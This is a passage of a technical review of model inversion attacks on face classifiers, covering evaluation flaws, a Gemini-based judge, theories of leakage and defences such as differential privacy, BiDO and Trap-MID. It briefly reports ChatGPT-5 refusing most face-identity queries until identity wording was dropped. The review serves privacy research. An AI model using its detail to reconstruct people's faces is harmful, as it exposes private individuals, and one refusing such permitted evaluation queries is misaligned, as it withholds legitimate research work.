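Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, tested how often this happens. They collected failed reconstructions, which did not look like the attacked person, and measured how often an evaluation classifier nevertheless identified them as that person. For comparison, they took the same number of random FFHQ photographs and assigned each one a random identity from FaceScrub. The numbers are percentages of images accepted:

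| Attack and target classifier | Evaluation classifier | Failed reconstructions | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-and-Play, ResNet-18 | Inception-v3 | 89 | 0.9 |
| Plug-and-Play, ResNet-18 | MaxViT | 74 | 0.2 |
| PLG-MI, VGG16 | FaceNet112 | 98 | 0.0 |

MaxViT is partly a transformer and differs considerably from ResNet-18, yet it still accepted about three quarters of the failures. The evaluator's training matters too. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) found that an adversarially trained evaluator identifies the attacked person at a different rate in the same images.

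Ho and colleagues conclude that many failed reconstructions contain Type I adversarial features, but the comparison with random photographs does not establish this, because an evaluator choosing among 530 people will match a randomly assigned identity only about 0.2% of the time. A better control would be photographs of strangers whom the target classifier also mistakes for the attacked person. If the evaluator accepted most of those too, it could be accepting the failed reconstructions because of a partial likeness, such as the right sex, hair and jaw.

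They also describe failed reconstructions and Type I adversarial examples as mathematically equivalent. This is true by definition, but the same definition covers an ordinary photograph of a stranger that the classifier mistakes for employee 17, and it doesn't identify what in the image causes the mistake. Whatever the cause, the objection to attack accuracy holds, because the evaluator accepts images that do not show the person.

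### Reassessing 27 attacks

Ho and colleagues then reassessed reconstructions from 27 set-ups using a different evaluator, Google's Gemini 2.0, a multimodal language model that can answer questions about images. The target classifier had no defence in 23 of the set-ups.

The table shows ten of these 23. The targets are VGG16 for CelebA, ResNet-18 for FaceScrub and ResNeSt-101 for the dogs. The false-positive rate is the share of judge-rejected images that the evaluation classifier accepted. All numbers are percentages.

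| Attack | Private data | GAN's training data | Attack accuracy | Accepted by judge | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KED-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 73.1 | 69.5 | 69.8 |
| KED-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 42.5 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| LOMMA | CelebA | CelebA | 90.1 | 79.9 | 90.7 |
| LOMMA | CelebA | FFHQ | 63.1 | 55.3 | 61.6 |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | 98.7 | 73.7 | 99.5 |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7 | 48.5 | 88.5 |
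| Plug-and-Play | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.4 | 28.4 | 90.1 |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9 | 34.5 | 94.6 |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5 | 1.6 | 72.2 |
| Plug-and-Play | Stanford Dogs | AFHQ Dogs | 82.0 | 74.6 | 61.1 |

Across all 23 undefended set-ups, the false-positive rate ranged from 41% to 99%. With the four defended classifiers it ranged from 15% to 41%.

The highest rate, 99% for PLG-MI with CelebA faces, is the share of reconstructions rejected by the judge that the evaluation classifier accepted. Out of every 1,000 reconstructions, the judge rejected about 263, and the classifier accepted 261 of those. The classifier also accepted 726 of the 737 that the judge accepted, so about 26% of the attack's reported successes, not 99%, were false by the judge's standard. This share of false successes is highest for IF-GMI with a generator trained on portraits, at about 98%. For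 Plug-and-Play against ResNet-18, it is 71%.

In most of the face set-ups, the evaluation classifier hardly distinguished between images that the judge accepted and those it rejected. For PLG-MI with CelebA faces, the classifier accepted 98.5% of the images that the judge accepted and 99.5% of those it rejected. For KED-MI, the classifier and the judge accepted similar shares of images overall (73% and 70%), but the classifier still accepted 75% of the images that the judge accepted and 70% of those it rejected. The classifier distinguished between the two groups better on dogs, where it accepted 89% and 61% respectively.

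The attacks also rank differently when the judge scores them. On CelebA faces, PLG-MI's attack accuracy is 26 percentage points higher than KED-MI's, but the judge's acceptance rate is only 4 points higher. LOMMA, which was probably added to KED-MI in these tests, beat KED-MI alone by 17 points in attack accuracy and 10 points in acceptance rate. According to the judge, LOMMA therefore produced better likenesses than PLG-MI.

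Attack accuracy also understates the harm from distribution shift. Replacing CelebA with FFHQ as the public data lowered PLG-MI's attack accuracy by 10 percentage points and the judge's acceptance rate by 25. For IF-GMI, replacing FFHQ with portraits lowered attack accuracy from 96% to 73% and the judge's acceptance rate from 34% to 2%.

Ho and colleagues' reconstructions may be poorer than those in the original papers. They obtained attack accuracies of 72% to 91% for Plug-and-Play on six FaceScrub classifiers, whereas Struppek and colleagues reported at least 89.6% on all of theirs. IF-GMI with portraits reached 72.5%, whereas Qiu and colleagues reported 94.9%. Ho and colleagues don't explain these differences, which are too small to account for the judge's acceptance rate of 27% to 47% on the six FaceScrub classifiers.

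### How the judge works

The judge receives one picture that combines a reconstruction with four real photographs of the attacked person, and is asked whether they show the same individual. The prompt includes instructions to allow for age, lighting, hairstyle and accessories, and to answer only yes or no. Each query cost about 0.03 US cents, so judging 71,880 reconstructions cost about 21 dollars.

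Ho and colleagues argue that Gemini is less likely to repeat the target classifier's mistakes because it did not learn to sort faces into the same fixed set of people. It can also answer no, which the evaluation classifier can't.

Ho and colleagues first tested Gemini on real photographs. With FaceScrub, it answered yes for 93.8% of pairs of the same person and 4.4% of pairs of different people. With CelebA, the figures were 94.9% and 8.3%. ChatGPT-5 refused to answer more than three quarters of these questions. When they removed the words about identity from the prompt, ChatGPT-5's refusals fell to under 2% and its accuracy was similar to Gemini's.

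Real photographs are an easier test than reconstructions, so the researchers also had four people judge each of 30 reconstructions from ten set-ups, covering five attacks. They kept the 215 images on which at least three people agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people accepted and 22.88% of those that people rejected.

These percentages are consistent with Gemini accepting 59 of the 62 images that people accepted and 35 of the 153 that people rejected. People therefore accepted 29% of the 215 reconstructions, while Gemini accepted 44%. People had rejected more than a third of the 94 images that Gemini accepted. Gemini was too lenient on this sample, so its acceptance rates may still overstate how often a person would recognise the face.

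In another comparison based on human judgement, Gemini accepted 15.1% of the images that people rejected, and the standard evaluation classifier accepted 43.7%. This is the most direct evidence that Gemini is the better evaluator. But 43.7% is far below most of the false-positive rates that Ho and colleagues obtained with Gemini as the reference, so human judgement has not directly confirmed the highest of those rates. They do not say which images they used in this comparison, or why Gemini's rate is lower than 22.88%.

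### Where the judge may be wrong

Ho and colleagues left out 85 of the 300 images in the human test because fewer than three of the four judges agreed. If all four answered yes or no, they split two to two on each of these. The test therefore measures Gemini's accuracy on the clearer images and gives little evidence of its accuracy on the 28% that divided the judges. The judges also compared faces from photographs, and a friend or colleague of the attacked person might recognise likenesses that they missed.

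Gemini's error rate probably varies between set-ups. It can't have wrongly accepted 23% of IF-GMI's portrait-based faces, because it accepted only 1.6% of them. Its false acceptances must be more common elsewhere, perhaps among the 64-by-64-pixel faces from KED-MI and PLG-MI, which have less detail for spotting a mismatch. It is therefore risky to conclude that KED-MI's small CelebA faces, with an acceptance rate of 70%, are much better likenesses than Plug-and-Play's larger FaceScrub faces, with 28%.

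The acceptance rate also depends on how the question is worded. Across three phrasings, it averaged 29.2% with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. Changing the reference photographs had much less effect, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and Gemini 2.5 gave almost the same result as Gemini 2.0 (29.1% and 28.4%). PLG-MI's 4-point lead over KED-MI is only slightly larger than the standard deviation across phrasings.

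A yes-or-no answer about identity also misses partial leakage. A reconstruction may have the correct sex, approximate age and hair colour without looking like the same person. The judge would correctly reject it as a match, but those details could still be private.

Attack accuracy can also understate how many reconstructions resemble the person. In the attacks on LLaVA, people accepted more of the reconstructions than the evaluation classifier did. Researchers therefore have to check the gap between the two measures for each attack, and no single correction would fix the published figures.

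### What the distance measures add

Feature distance in GMI and KED-MI is computed with the evaluation classifier, so it isn't an independent check. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance from each image's features to the average features of the attacked person's photographs. In attacks on VGG16, the distance was 2,012 for GMI, 2,256 for the pixel search's meaningless patterns and 2,425 for realistic but unrelated faces. By this measure, the meaningless patterns were closer to the person than the unrelated faces were, presumably because the search had pushed the patterns towards features that both VGG16 and the evaluation classifier associate with the person.

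The distance from a reconstruction to the nearest training photograph does not always change much when attack accuracy does. With FFHQ as the public data, KED-MI's attack accuracy was more than twice GMI's, but its distance was 2,994, compared with 3,014 for GMI.

FaceNet distance is more informative because FaceNet was trained on a separate collection of faces, so a reconstruction that exploits a quirk of the target classifier is less likely to fool FaceNet too. But Struppek and colleagues do not give the distance from a reconstruction to photographs of other people, so a reader can't tell whether a typical value of 0.72 would distinguish the attacked person from someone who looks similar. An average can also hide a mixture of good likenesses and complete failures.

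FID compares the images only as groups. If an attack reconstructed every employee perfectly but swapped all their names, FID would be excellent.

Chen and colleagues calculated FID only from reconstructions that the evaluation classifier accepted. They noticed that these tend to have a lower FID than the rest, and wanted a measure that would provide information beyond attack accuracy. Struppek and colleagues object that an attack could then get a good FID from a few successes while producing mostly unrelated faces.

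Computing FID only on faces that the evaluation classifier accepted affects the comparison between GMI and KED-MI. Against VGG16, the classifier accepted 21% of GMI's faces and 72% of KED-MI's. Leaving out the failures should help GMI more, yet KED-MI still has the lower FID. However, FID tends to be higher when calculated from fewer images, which works against GMI. The accepted faces also include any false positives.

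### Accepted, recognisable or copied

Zhang and colleagues write that GMI can "reveal private training data of DNNs with high fidelity". This could mean that another classifier identifies the reconstructed image as the attacked person, that a human would recognise the person, or that the image reproduces a training photograph, and each claim needs different evidence.

For all the inversion attacks, there is evidence that a classifier other than the one attacked labels the reconstructions as the target person. This result is meaningful because GMI's inpainting control showed that a realistic face alone is not enough to get that label.

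The evidence that people would recognise the faces is weaker and varies between attacks. GMI was not among the 27 set-ups, and its paper provides only attribute classifier results and a few example images. For KED-MI, LOMMA and PLG-MI, Gemini accepted 66% to 80% of the faces when the public photographs came from CelebA, and 36% to 55% when they came from FFHQ. Gemini's judgements and FaceNet distance give moderate support for the claim that Plug-and-Play produces recognisable likenesses of some people, but not of the 90% or more that its attack accuracy suggests. IF-GMI has similar support with FFHQ and almost none with portraits. Ho and colleagues do not break down the human judgements by attack, so their study gives no human recognition rate for any of these attacks individually.

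None of the attacks has been shown to reproduce a training photograph from the classifier alone. The closest evidence comes from GMI's tests with damaged photographs, where the researchers could compare the result with the original pixel by pixel. Starting from a blurred photograph, GMI reached a PSNR of about 22.0 dB, compared with 20.8 dB for the control that did not use the target classifier. At 22 dB, the typical error is about 20 steps on the 255-step scale of pixel values, so even this result was far from an exact copy.

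A reconstruction could also be a copy of a public photograph. To check for this, Chen and colleagues showed each reconstruction next to the public face most similar to the real person under attack. The two faces differed, so they concluded that the attacks do not simply reproduce memorised public faces. But the generator could still have reproduced some other public photograph, because they did not search for the public face closest to the reconstruction.

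Struppek and colleagues did not aim to copy training photographs, and they think a generator trained on FFHQ probably can't produce an image close to a FaceScrub photograph. The attack can still do harm, because a new image of a person can identify them just as well as a copy of a training photograph.

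## What makes a classifier easy to invert

The same attack works much better on some classifiers than on others. GMI's attack accuracy was 28% against VGG16 and 46% against face.evoLVe, although both were trained on the same photographs. Researchers have studied whether such differences depend on how well a classifier predicts, how closely it memorises individual photographs, which features it relies on and where its gradients point. Most of their experiments measure leakage by attack accuracy, which depends on whether an evaluation classifier classifies the reconstructed image as the target, so the results are only indirect evidence of what a person would recognise.

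### A theorem about predictive power

Zhang and colleagues proved that the more a classifier's predictions depend on a sensitive feature, the more an ideal attacker can learn about that feature. The formulas here apply when the attacker has no photograph of the person. If the attacker already has part of one, such as the background, every term is also conditional on that part.

Let $p(x|y)$ be the true distribution of the sensitive feature $x$ in class $y$, and $p_f(y|x)$ the score that classifier $f$ gives the class. The predictive power of the feature is

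$$U_f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x|y)}\left[\log p_f(y|x) - \log p_f(y)\right],$$

where $p_f(y)$ is the average score over people in general. It measures how much knowing the feature raises the log score of the right class.

The ideal attacker combines the classifier's scores with a prior $p(x)$, which describes how common each value of the feature is among people in general. Bayes' rule gives the attacker's best guess:

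$$p_f(x|y) = \frac{p_f(y|x)\,p(x)}{p_f(y)}.$$

Substituting this guess into the KL divergence from the true distribution gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(x|y)\,\|\,p_f(x|y)\right) = D_{\text{KL}}\left(p(x|y)\,\|\,p(x)\right) - U_f(y).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the classifier, so any increase in predictive power brings the attacker's guess closer to the truth by the same amount.

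Suppose the feature is whether employee 17 wears glasses. Half of all people wear them, but employee 17 does in 90% of photographs. One classifier gives employee 17 a score of 0.9 for a face with glasses and 0.1 for a face without. Its average score is 0.5, so the attacker's guess is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.9, which is exactly right. Another classifier gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and the attacker's guess is 0.6. The divergence from the truth is then

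$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.226 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms. The feature's predictive power is 0.368 nats under the better classifier and 0.142 under the other, and the difference is again 0.226.

Predictive power isn't the same as confidence. If a classifier gave scores of 0.99 and 0.01, the attacker would guess 0.99, which is too high, and predictive power would fall to 0.224.

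The theorem assumes that the attacker has a good prior and can compute the whole distribution exactly. Real attacks search for pictures with high scores instead. In the example, both classifiers give glasses the higher score, so a search for the best-scoring face would return one with glasses either way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that repeating the search from random starting points could produce a distribution. But a search that stops at the nearest local maximum doesn't produce pictures in proportion to their probability, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that GMI will work better against the better classifier.

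"The Secret Revealer", the paper that introduced GMI, tested whether classifiers with more predictive power are easier to invert. It measured predictive power as the difference in test accuracy between whole pictures and pictures without the sensitive part. To vary it, the paper changed the number of training photographs per class, added dropout, which switches off random units during training, and added batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network. GMI generally did better against classifiers with more predictive power, and the trend was the same across architectures. However, each of these changes affects more than predictive power, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Batch normalisation, for example, also changes the gradients that the attack follows.

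A simpler intervention is to stop training early. When Torp and colleagues did this with a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, its test accuracy was 91.7% instead of 95.8%, and the Plug-and-Play attack's accuracy fell from 88.1% to 63.4%. With a ResNet-18, test accuracy was 89.0% instead of 95.0%, and attack accuracy fell from 90.3% to 62.0%.

### Two meanings of leakage in the dispute over overfitting

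Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They linked privacy risk to overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. For a given performance on the training data, more overfitting means less predictive power on new data.

They analysed an attacker who knows everything in a person's record except one attribute, such as a genetic marker. The attacker tries each possible value and keeps the one that makes the model's prediction fit best. Their measure of success, the attribute advantage, is the attacker's accuracy on people in the training data minus the accuracy on people in general. For an attribute with two equally common values, it is

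$$\text{Adv} = \Phi(\tau / 2\sigma_S) - \Phi(\tau / 2\sigma_D).$$

Here $\tau$ is the attribute's influence, meaning how much the attribute changes the prediction. The model's typical error is $\sigma_S$ on training data and $\sigma_D$ on new data, and $\Phi(v)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $v$.

With $\tau = 2$, $\sigma_S = 1$ and $\sigma_D = 2$, the attacker is right about 84% of people in the training data and 69% of others, an advantage of 15 percentage points. If the model doesn't overfit and both errors are 1, the attacker is right about 84% of both groups and the advantage is zero. Overfitting alone doesn't guarantee a large advantage. With $\tau = 10$ and the original errors, the attacker is right about nearly everyone in both groups, and the advantage is only 0.6 points.

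Yeom and colleagues considered comparing the attacker with someone who knows the general population but has no access to the model. They rejected this comparison because it would make an accurate model seem to leak merely by learning general patterns, which they did not want to count as a risk to people in the training data. Zhang and colleagues do count such patterns, and they also object that Yeom's attacker knows the joint distribution of features and labels, which in Zhang's setting would already reveal what each class looks like.

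Both theorems can be true because they measure different things. If each class is one person, a classifier that recognises new photographs of employee 17 has learned the general pattern of that employee's face. By Yeom's measure, this may not count as leakage, because the pattern fits photographs outside the training set equally well. But an inversion attack exposes that pattern, which is a leak from employee 17's point of view.

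Yeom and colleagues also proved that overfitting isn't necessary for membership inference. A rigged training algorithm can hide the list of training records in the model's outputs for secret queries, while the model generalises almost as well as before.

### Memorised labels and deleted pixels

Torp and colleagues tested memorisation directly in July 2026. They trained a ResNet-152 on FaceScrub after shuffling the labels, so that the photographs under each label showed many different people. The network could learn these labels only by memorising individual photographs. It was 99.6% accurate on the training photographs but only 0.1% on new ones.

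The Plug-and-Play attack failed when the labels were shuffled. The FaceNet distance from a reconstruction to the nearest training photograph with the same label was 1.25, compared with 0.77 when the labels were correct. Torp and colleagues conclude that memorisation doesn't drive leakage. But shuffling also filled each class with unrelated people, leaving no common face to reconstruct. The test therefore shows that memorisation alone isn't enough for inversion to work, but memorisation could still contribute to leakage when each label belongs to one person.

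In a second experiment, they deleted about 98% of the pixels in every photograph before training. A ResNet-152 trained this way was 91.0% accurate on test photographs, and the attack reached 59.2%. This is close to the 63.4% for the classifier trained on full photographs but stopped early, so deleting the pixels gave little protection beyond what came from the lower accuracy.

The share of deleted pixels overstates how much information was missing. The remaining 2.2% of a 224-by-224 picture is about 1,100 pixels, about as many as in a 33-by-33 picture. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and StyleGAN2 can fill in the gaps with realistic detail.

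The third experiment used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence between the training pictures and the values inside the network. The BiDO defence is meant to reduce this dependence. Torp and colleagues changed its settings until HSIC in three of the four layers they measured fell from about 74 to between 1 and 9. Attack accuracy rose slightly, from 78.0% to 81.5%. Reducing HSIC is therefore not enough to prevent inversion, though other measures of dependence might behave differently.

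### Features that people can't see

Torp and colleagues propose that leakage depends on whether a classifier uses robust or non-robust features, a distinction from research on adversarial examples. A robust feature, such as the width of the jaw, still identifies the person after a small adversarial change to the picture. A non-robust feature also helps identify people in new photographs, but people can't see it, and a small adversarial change can reverse it.

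Such a feature might be a fixed pattern of slightly lighter and darker pixels. Suppose that each of the 12,288 values in employee 17's photographs differs from the average by 0.001 in the direction of this pattern. A classifier that adds up the differences gets about 12.3. If the values otherwise vary independently by about 0.05, the sum varies by about 5.5, so 12.3 is a useful clue. But an attacker can turn it into −12.3 by changing each value by only 0.002. (Pixels in real photographs don't vary independently, so this only illustrates the principle.)

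A classifier that relied on many such patterns could identify employee 17 mostly from features that a person would not recognise. An inversion attack might then find a picture that scores highly for employee 17, but the face in it may not look like theirs.

### The fit between robustness and leakage

To test this idea, Torp and colleagues measured how well classifiers resist adversarial examples, comparing undefended classifiers with ones protected by three defences. MID limits how much information about the picture the network passes on, BiDO penalises dependence on the picture, and TL-DMI trains only the later layers on private data.

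They used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of pictures that it still labels correctly under all four. With the usual bound of 0.031 per pixel, nearly every classifier scored zero, so they used much smaller bounds. The results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub are in per cent:

| Defence | Attack accuracy | Clean accuracy | Robust, 0.0025 | Robust, 0.0005 | Robust, 0.00001 |
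|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 95.8 | 12.2 | 89.9 | 96.0 |
| BiDO | 78.0 | 92.8 | 12.1 | 84.7 | 92.3 |
| MID | 39.1 | 95.0 | 0.6 | 77.0 | 92.8 |
| TL-DMI | 19.0 | 91.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered pictures. All three bounds are smaller than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital picture. Bounds this small are useful for studying what a classifier relies on, but they don't show how it would fare against a typical attack.

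In this table, classifiers that leak less are also less robust. The pattern is less consistent on CelebA, where MID reduced attack accuracy against ResNet-18 from 63.4% to 38.6%. Robust accuracy fell at the two smaller bounds but rose from 8.4% to 16.8% at the 0.0025 bound.

Torp and colleagues then fitted a formula to 18 classifiers, covering both datasets and two architectures:

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_{\text{clean}} + \beta_2 A_{0.0025} + \beta_3 A_{0.0005} + \beta_4 A_{0.00001},$$

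where $\mu$ is the predicted attack accuracy and each $A$ is the classifier's accuracy on clean pictures or under the given bound. The fit was very close, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.952 (1 would be perfect) and an average error of 4.2 percentage points. They tried 56 versions of the analysis and report that the relationship held in all of them.

This is a correlation, and a formula with five coefficients has a lot of freedom to fit 18 classifiers. Six of the 18 use versions of TL-DMI. At the 0.0005 bound, all six had a robust accuracy below 15%, while the other 12 were all above 39%. Part of the fit may therefore reflect some other difference between TL-DMI and the rest.

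Torp and colleagues also conclude that clean accuracy adds almost nothing once robust accuracy is known. But in 16 of the 18 classifiers, accuracy under the smallest bound is within seven points of clean accuracy, so the formula can hardly separate their effects. The conclusion doesn't contradict the link Zhang and colleagues found between predictive power and leakage, because clean accuracy alone has a correlation of about 0.68 with attack accuracy across the 18 classifiers.

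The formula left out defences that work by disrupting the gradients an attack follows, because Torp and colleagues did not expect the relationship to hold for these defences. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues found that the formula fitted a wider set of defences and training methods poorly (pseudo-$R^2$ 0.317). The relationship was stronger when they used adapted attacks and a robust evaluation classifier (pseudo-$R^2$ 0.740).

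### Training a classifier to use non-robust features

Torp and colleagues also tested the explanation with an intervention that they call anti-adversarial training. At each step, the owner takes a photograph of employee 17 and chooses another person at random, say employee 402. The owner computes a tiny perturbation $\delta$ that pushes the classifier towards 402, then trains the classifier to label the original photograph as 17 and the altered one as 402:

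$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(x, 17) + \lambda \min_{\delta} \ell(x + \delta, 402)\right].$$

Here $\ell$ is the classifier's loss, $\theta$ its weights and $\lambda$ the weight of the added term. To a person, both pictures show employee 17. The classifier can tell them apart only by the perturbation, so it learns to rely more on such features. Ordinary adversarial training has the opposite effect, because it trains the classifier to label the altered picture as 17.

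In an experiment with ten ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub, adding the extra term to a randomly chosen half reduced the Plug-and-Play attack's accuracy from 84% to 6.5%.

A loss of accuracy can't explain so large a drop. Smith and colleagues measured 94.1% clean accuracy for a classifier trained this way and 94.3% for an undefended one. They also found a FaceNet distance of 1.23 for its reconstructions and 0.81 for the undefended classifier's, so the result doesn't depend only on the evaluation classifier.

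Because the assignment was random, the experiment is strong evidence that the extra training term lowers leakage under this attack. It is weaker evidence that non-robust features are the reason, because the term also changes the gradients the attack follows, so the attack might have failed to find information that was still there. Smith and colleagues tested this possibility with different losses and larger steps, and attack accuracy on FaceScrub stayed at 5.8%. This makes a failed search less likely, though a better attack could still exist.

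### Gradients that a generator can follow

Peng and colleagues (2025) proposed a geometric explanation for why some features help an inversion attack more than others. The generator passes on only the part of the classifier's gradient that lies along realistic images, so they predicted that a classifier leaks more when that part makes up a larger share of its gradient, which means a higher alignment score.

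To test this, they retrained classifiers to have better-aligned gradients. The owner doesn't know which generator an attacker will use, so they estimated the directions of realistic change with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion. They then added a reward for alignment to the usual training loss. The attack on the retrained classifiers was GMI with LOMMA's logit loss, but not its extra networks, and a StyleGAN generator. These are the results for a FaceNet classifier of 100 people from CelebA:

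| Alignment score | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy (%) | Distance to nearest photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.175 (ordinary training) | 96.5 | 77.9 | 1,452 |
| 0.253 | 94.9 | 79.7 | 1,414 |
| 0.339 | 93.8 | 80.8 | 1,408 |
| 0.406 | 91.8 | 69.7 | 1,614 |

A random gradient would score about 0.144 here. Raising the score to 0.339 increased attack accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, even though clean accuracy fell by almost as much. At higher scores, leakage fell, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the continued loss of clean accuracy. They found the same rise and fall with a ResNet-152.

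This intervention supports the hypothesis, but the increase is small and the researchers attacked each classifier only once. They could test it only on 64×64-pixel images, because the calculations for 224×224 images need about 150 times as much memory.

One mathematical step in the method is also wrong. To save computation, Peng and colleagues rewarded the alignment of the summed gradients for all the people instead of the average alignment of the separate gradients. They tried to prove that increasing the first also raises a lower bound on the second, but the proof reverses an inequality. Suppose two gradients of equal length lie 60 degrees to either side of a direction that the generator can follow. Each has an alignment of 0.5, but their sum has an alignment of 1. Training could therefore raise the score for the sum without improving the alignment of either gradient. The experimental result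 doesn't depend on this proof, because they measured alignment during an attack on a retrained classifier and found that it had risen.

AlignMI averages gradients over altered copies of the picture at each step, which improves alignment without changing the classifier. With 50 randomly cropped, flipped and rotated copies, it raised the Plug-and-Play attack's accuracy against a ResNet-18 from 81.5% to 93.8% on FaceScrub and from 86.1% to 91.3% on CelebA. Better alignment may not be the only reason for these gains, because the altered copies also guard against fragile patterns. AlignMI didn't help KED-MI with LOMMA against a VGG16 when the public faces came from FFHQ, and attack accuracy stayed at about 26%.

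Alignment doesn't explain why more accurate classifiers leak more. Peng and colleagues compared versions of VGG16 saved at different stages of training and found that the alignment score stayed about the same as accuracy changed.

Alignment might, however, help explain the connection with robustness. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which robust classifiers' gradients followed visible features, such as the eyes and mouth. A generator trained on faces can change these features, so more of a robust classifier's gradient should reach the latent vector. But in their test on 48 classifiers, alignment predicted leakage poorly, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.244 on the classifiers used for fitting and 0.085 on the others. They note that alignment depends on the attack's generator, loss and current image, whereas robust accuracy can be measured without running an inversion attack.

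## Defences against model inversion, and attacks adapted to them

The owner of a classifier can try to train it so that an inversion attack recovers less. Differential privacy, the best-known formal guarantee for training data, does little against inversion because it protects individual photographs, while inversion recovers what a person's photographs have in common. Defences designed against inversion lower attack accuracy in the usual tests, but in October 2026 Smith and colleagues regained much of the lost accuracy by changing only the attack's loss and step size.

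### Differential privacy protects a photograph, not a face

Differential privacy limits how much any single training record can influence the result of training. Let $M$ be a training procedure that involves chance, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two collections of photographs that differ in one photograph. The procedure is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible classifiers,

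$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the pixel bound of adversarial examples. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, including the photograph can make an outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. At $\epsilon = 10$ the factor is about 22,000, which limits very little. A low $\epsilon$ protects against membership inference because the same classifier would have been almost as likely without the photograph.

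The owner usually obtains the guarantee by adding noise during training. For each batch, they compute a separate gradient for every image, shorten any gradient longer than a fixed limit, add the gradients together, and add random noise to the total.

Zhang and colleagues found it hard to train a useful face classifier this way, so they tested GMI on MNIST instead. They trained five small networks with two hidden layers on the digits 0 to 4, one without noise and four with noise that gave an $\epsilon$ of 9.89, 4.94, 0.98 and 0.10. The attacker trained the GAN on the digits 5 to 9 and also had private pictures with the centre masked. The results cover 640 of these pictures, each attacked from five random starts.

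Even with differential privacy at $\epsilon = 0.1$, GMI had a higher attack accuracy than the inpainting control, which fills in the masked part without using the target classifier. More noise didn't reliably weaken the attack, which did better at $\epsilon = 0.1$ than at about 1, where less noise is added. Zhang and colleagues explain that differential privacy hides whether a single picture was in the training set but isn't designed to hide what a class looks like. They add that a network prevented from learning individual pictures may learn the general features of the class better, which helps the attacker.

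The test's settings show how this can happen. Each picture's gradient was limited to a length of 1.5. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the noise had a standard deviation of 42 in any one direction, which is 28 times that limit. Noise this large hides a single picture's contribution, but if the gradients of all 256 pictures in a batch point the same way, their sum can have a length of up to 384.

Digits are an easy case for the attacker because each class has thousands of pictures by many writers, and the shape they share is already known. In the face data that Zhang and colleagues used elsewhere, each of the 1,000 people had about 30 photographs, so a batch of 256 would contain, on average, fewer than one photograph of a given person. Noise of the same size would hide that person's face as well as the individual photographs, but the classifier would probably not learn to recognise that person either.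 The MNIST result therefore doesn't show that a face classifier with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 would leak faces, and the more immediate problem is that nobody in this test trained a useful one.

A guarantee for each photograph also gets weaker when it has to cover a whole person. Removing all 30 of a person's photographs multiplies $\epsilon$ by 30, so 0.1 becomes 3 and the factor $e^\epsilon$ rises from 1.11 to about 20. Requiring an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 for the whole person would defeat the classifier's purpose, because it would have to be almost as likely to recognise employee 17 if it had never been given a photograph of them. Zhang and colleagues leave open what kind of guarantee would suit inversion.

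### Eight defences designed against inversion

MID, from 2020, and BiDO, from 2022, try to limit what the network keeps of its input. A photograph contains much that a classifier doesn't need in order to name the person, and the designers of both defences expected an attacker to exploit any of it that the network passes on. MID adds a penalty on an estimate of mutual information, which measures how much the values inside the network reveal about the photograph. BiDO uses HSIC, another measure of dependence, and minimises

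$$\ell + \lambda_x \sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(X, Z_j) - \lambda_y \sum_j \mathrm{HSIC}(Z_j, Y),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss, $X$ the photographs, $Z_j$ the values at layer $j$ and $Y$ the labels. The second term discourages dependence on the photograph, and the third encourages dependence on the label so that the classifier stays accurate. With its usual settings, BiDO doesn't seem to achieve its first aim. Torp and colleagues measured an HSIC between photographs and layers of about 74 for a BiDO classifier and about 72 for an undefended one.

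Model owners often take a network pretrained on public images and fine-tune all its weights on their private photographs. TL-DMI, a defence from 2024, freezes the early layers and fine-tunes only the later ones, so fewer weights can hold private information.

Three other defences from 2024 disturb the gradients that the attacker follows. One is negative label smoothing, from the group that had designed the Plug-and-Play attack. Ordinary training aims for a score of 1 for the right person $c$ and 0 for everybody else. With $C$ people, negative label smoothing aims for

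$$q_c = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{C}, \qquad q_k = \frac{\alpha}{C} \;\text{ for everybody else},$$

where $\alpha$ is negative. For 530 people and $\alpha = -0.05$, the aim is about 1.05 for the right person and slightly less than 0 for the others. No score can reach these values, so training keeps pushing the scores apart and the classifier becomes overconfident. This changes how the scores vary from one face to the next, and the attacker's search depends on that variation.

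RoLSS and RoLSS-SSF change the network's structure. In a ResNet, each block adds its input $h$ to the output of its layers, $F(h)$. This skip connection gives the gradient a direct path back around the block's layers. RoLSS removes the skip connections from the last stage of the network, while RoLSS-SSF only weakens them.

Trap-MID, also from 2024, trains the classifier to respond to a hidden trigger pattern for each person, so that any picture containing employee 17's trigger gets the label 17. Adding the trigger raises the score more easily than finding the right face, so the attacker's search should end at a picture that contains the trigger but reveals little about the person.

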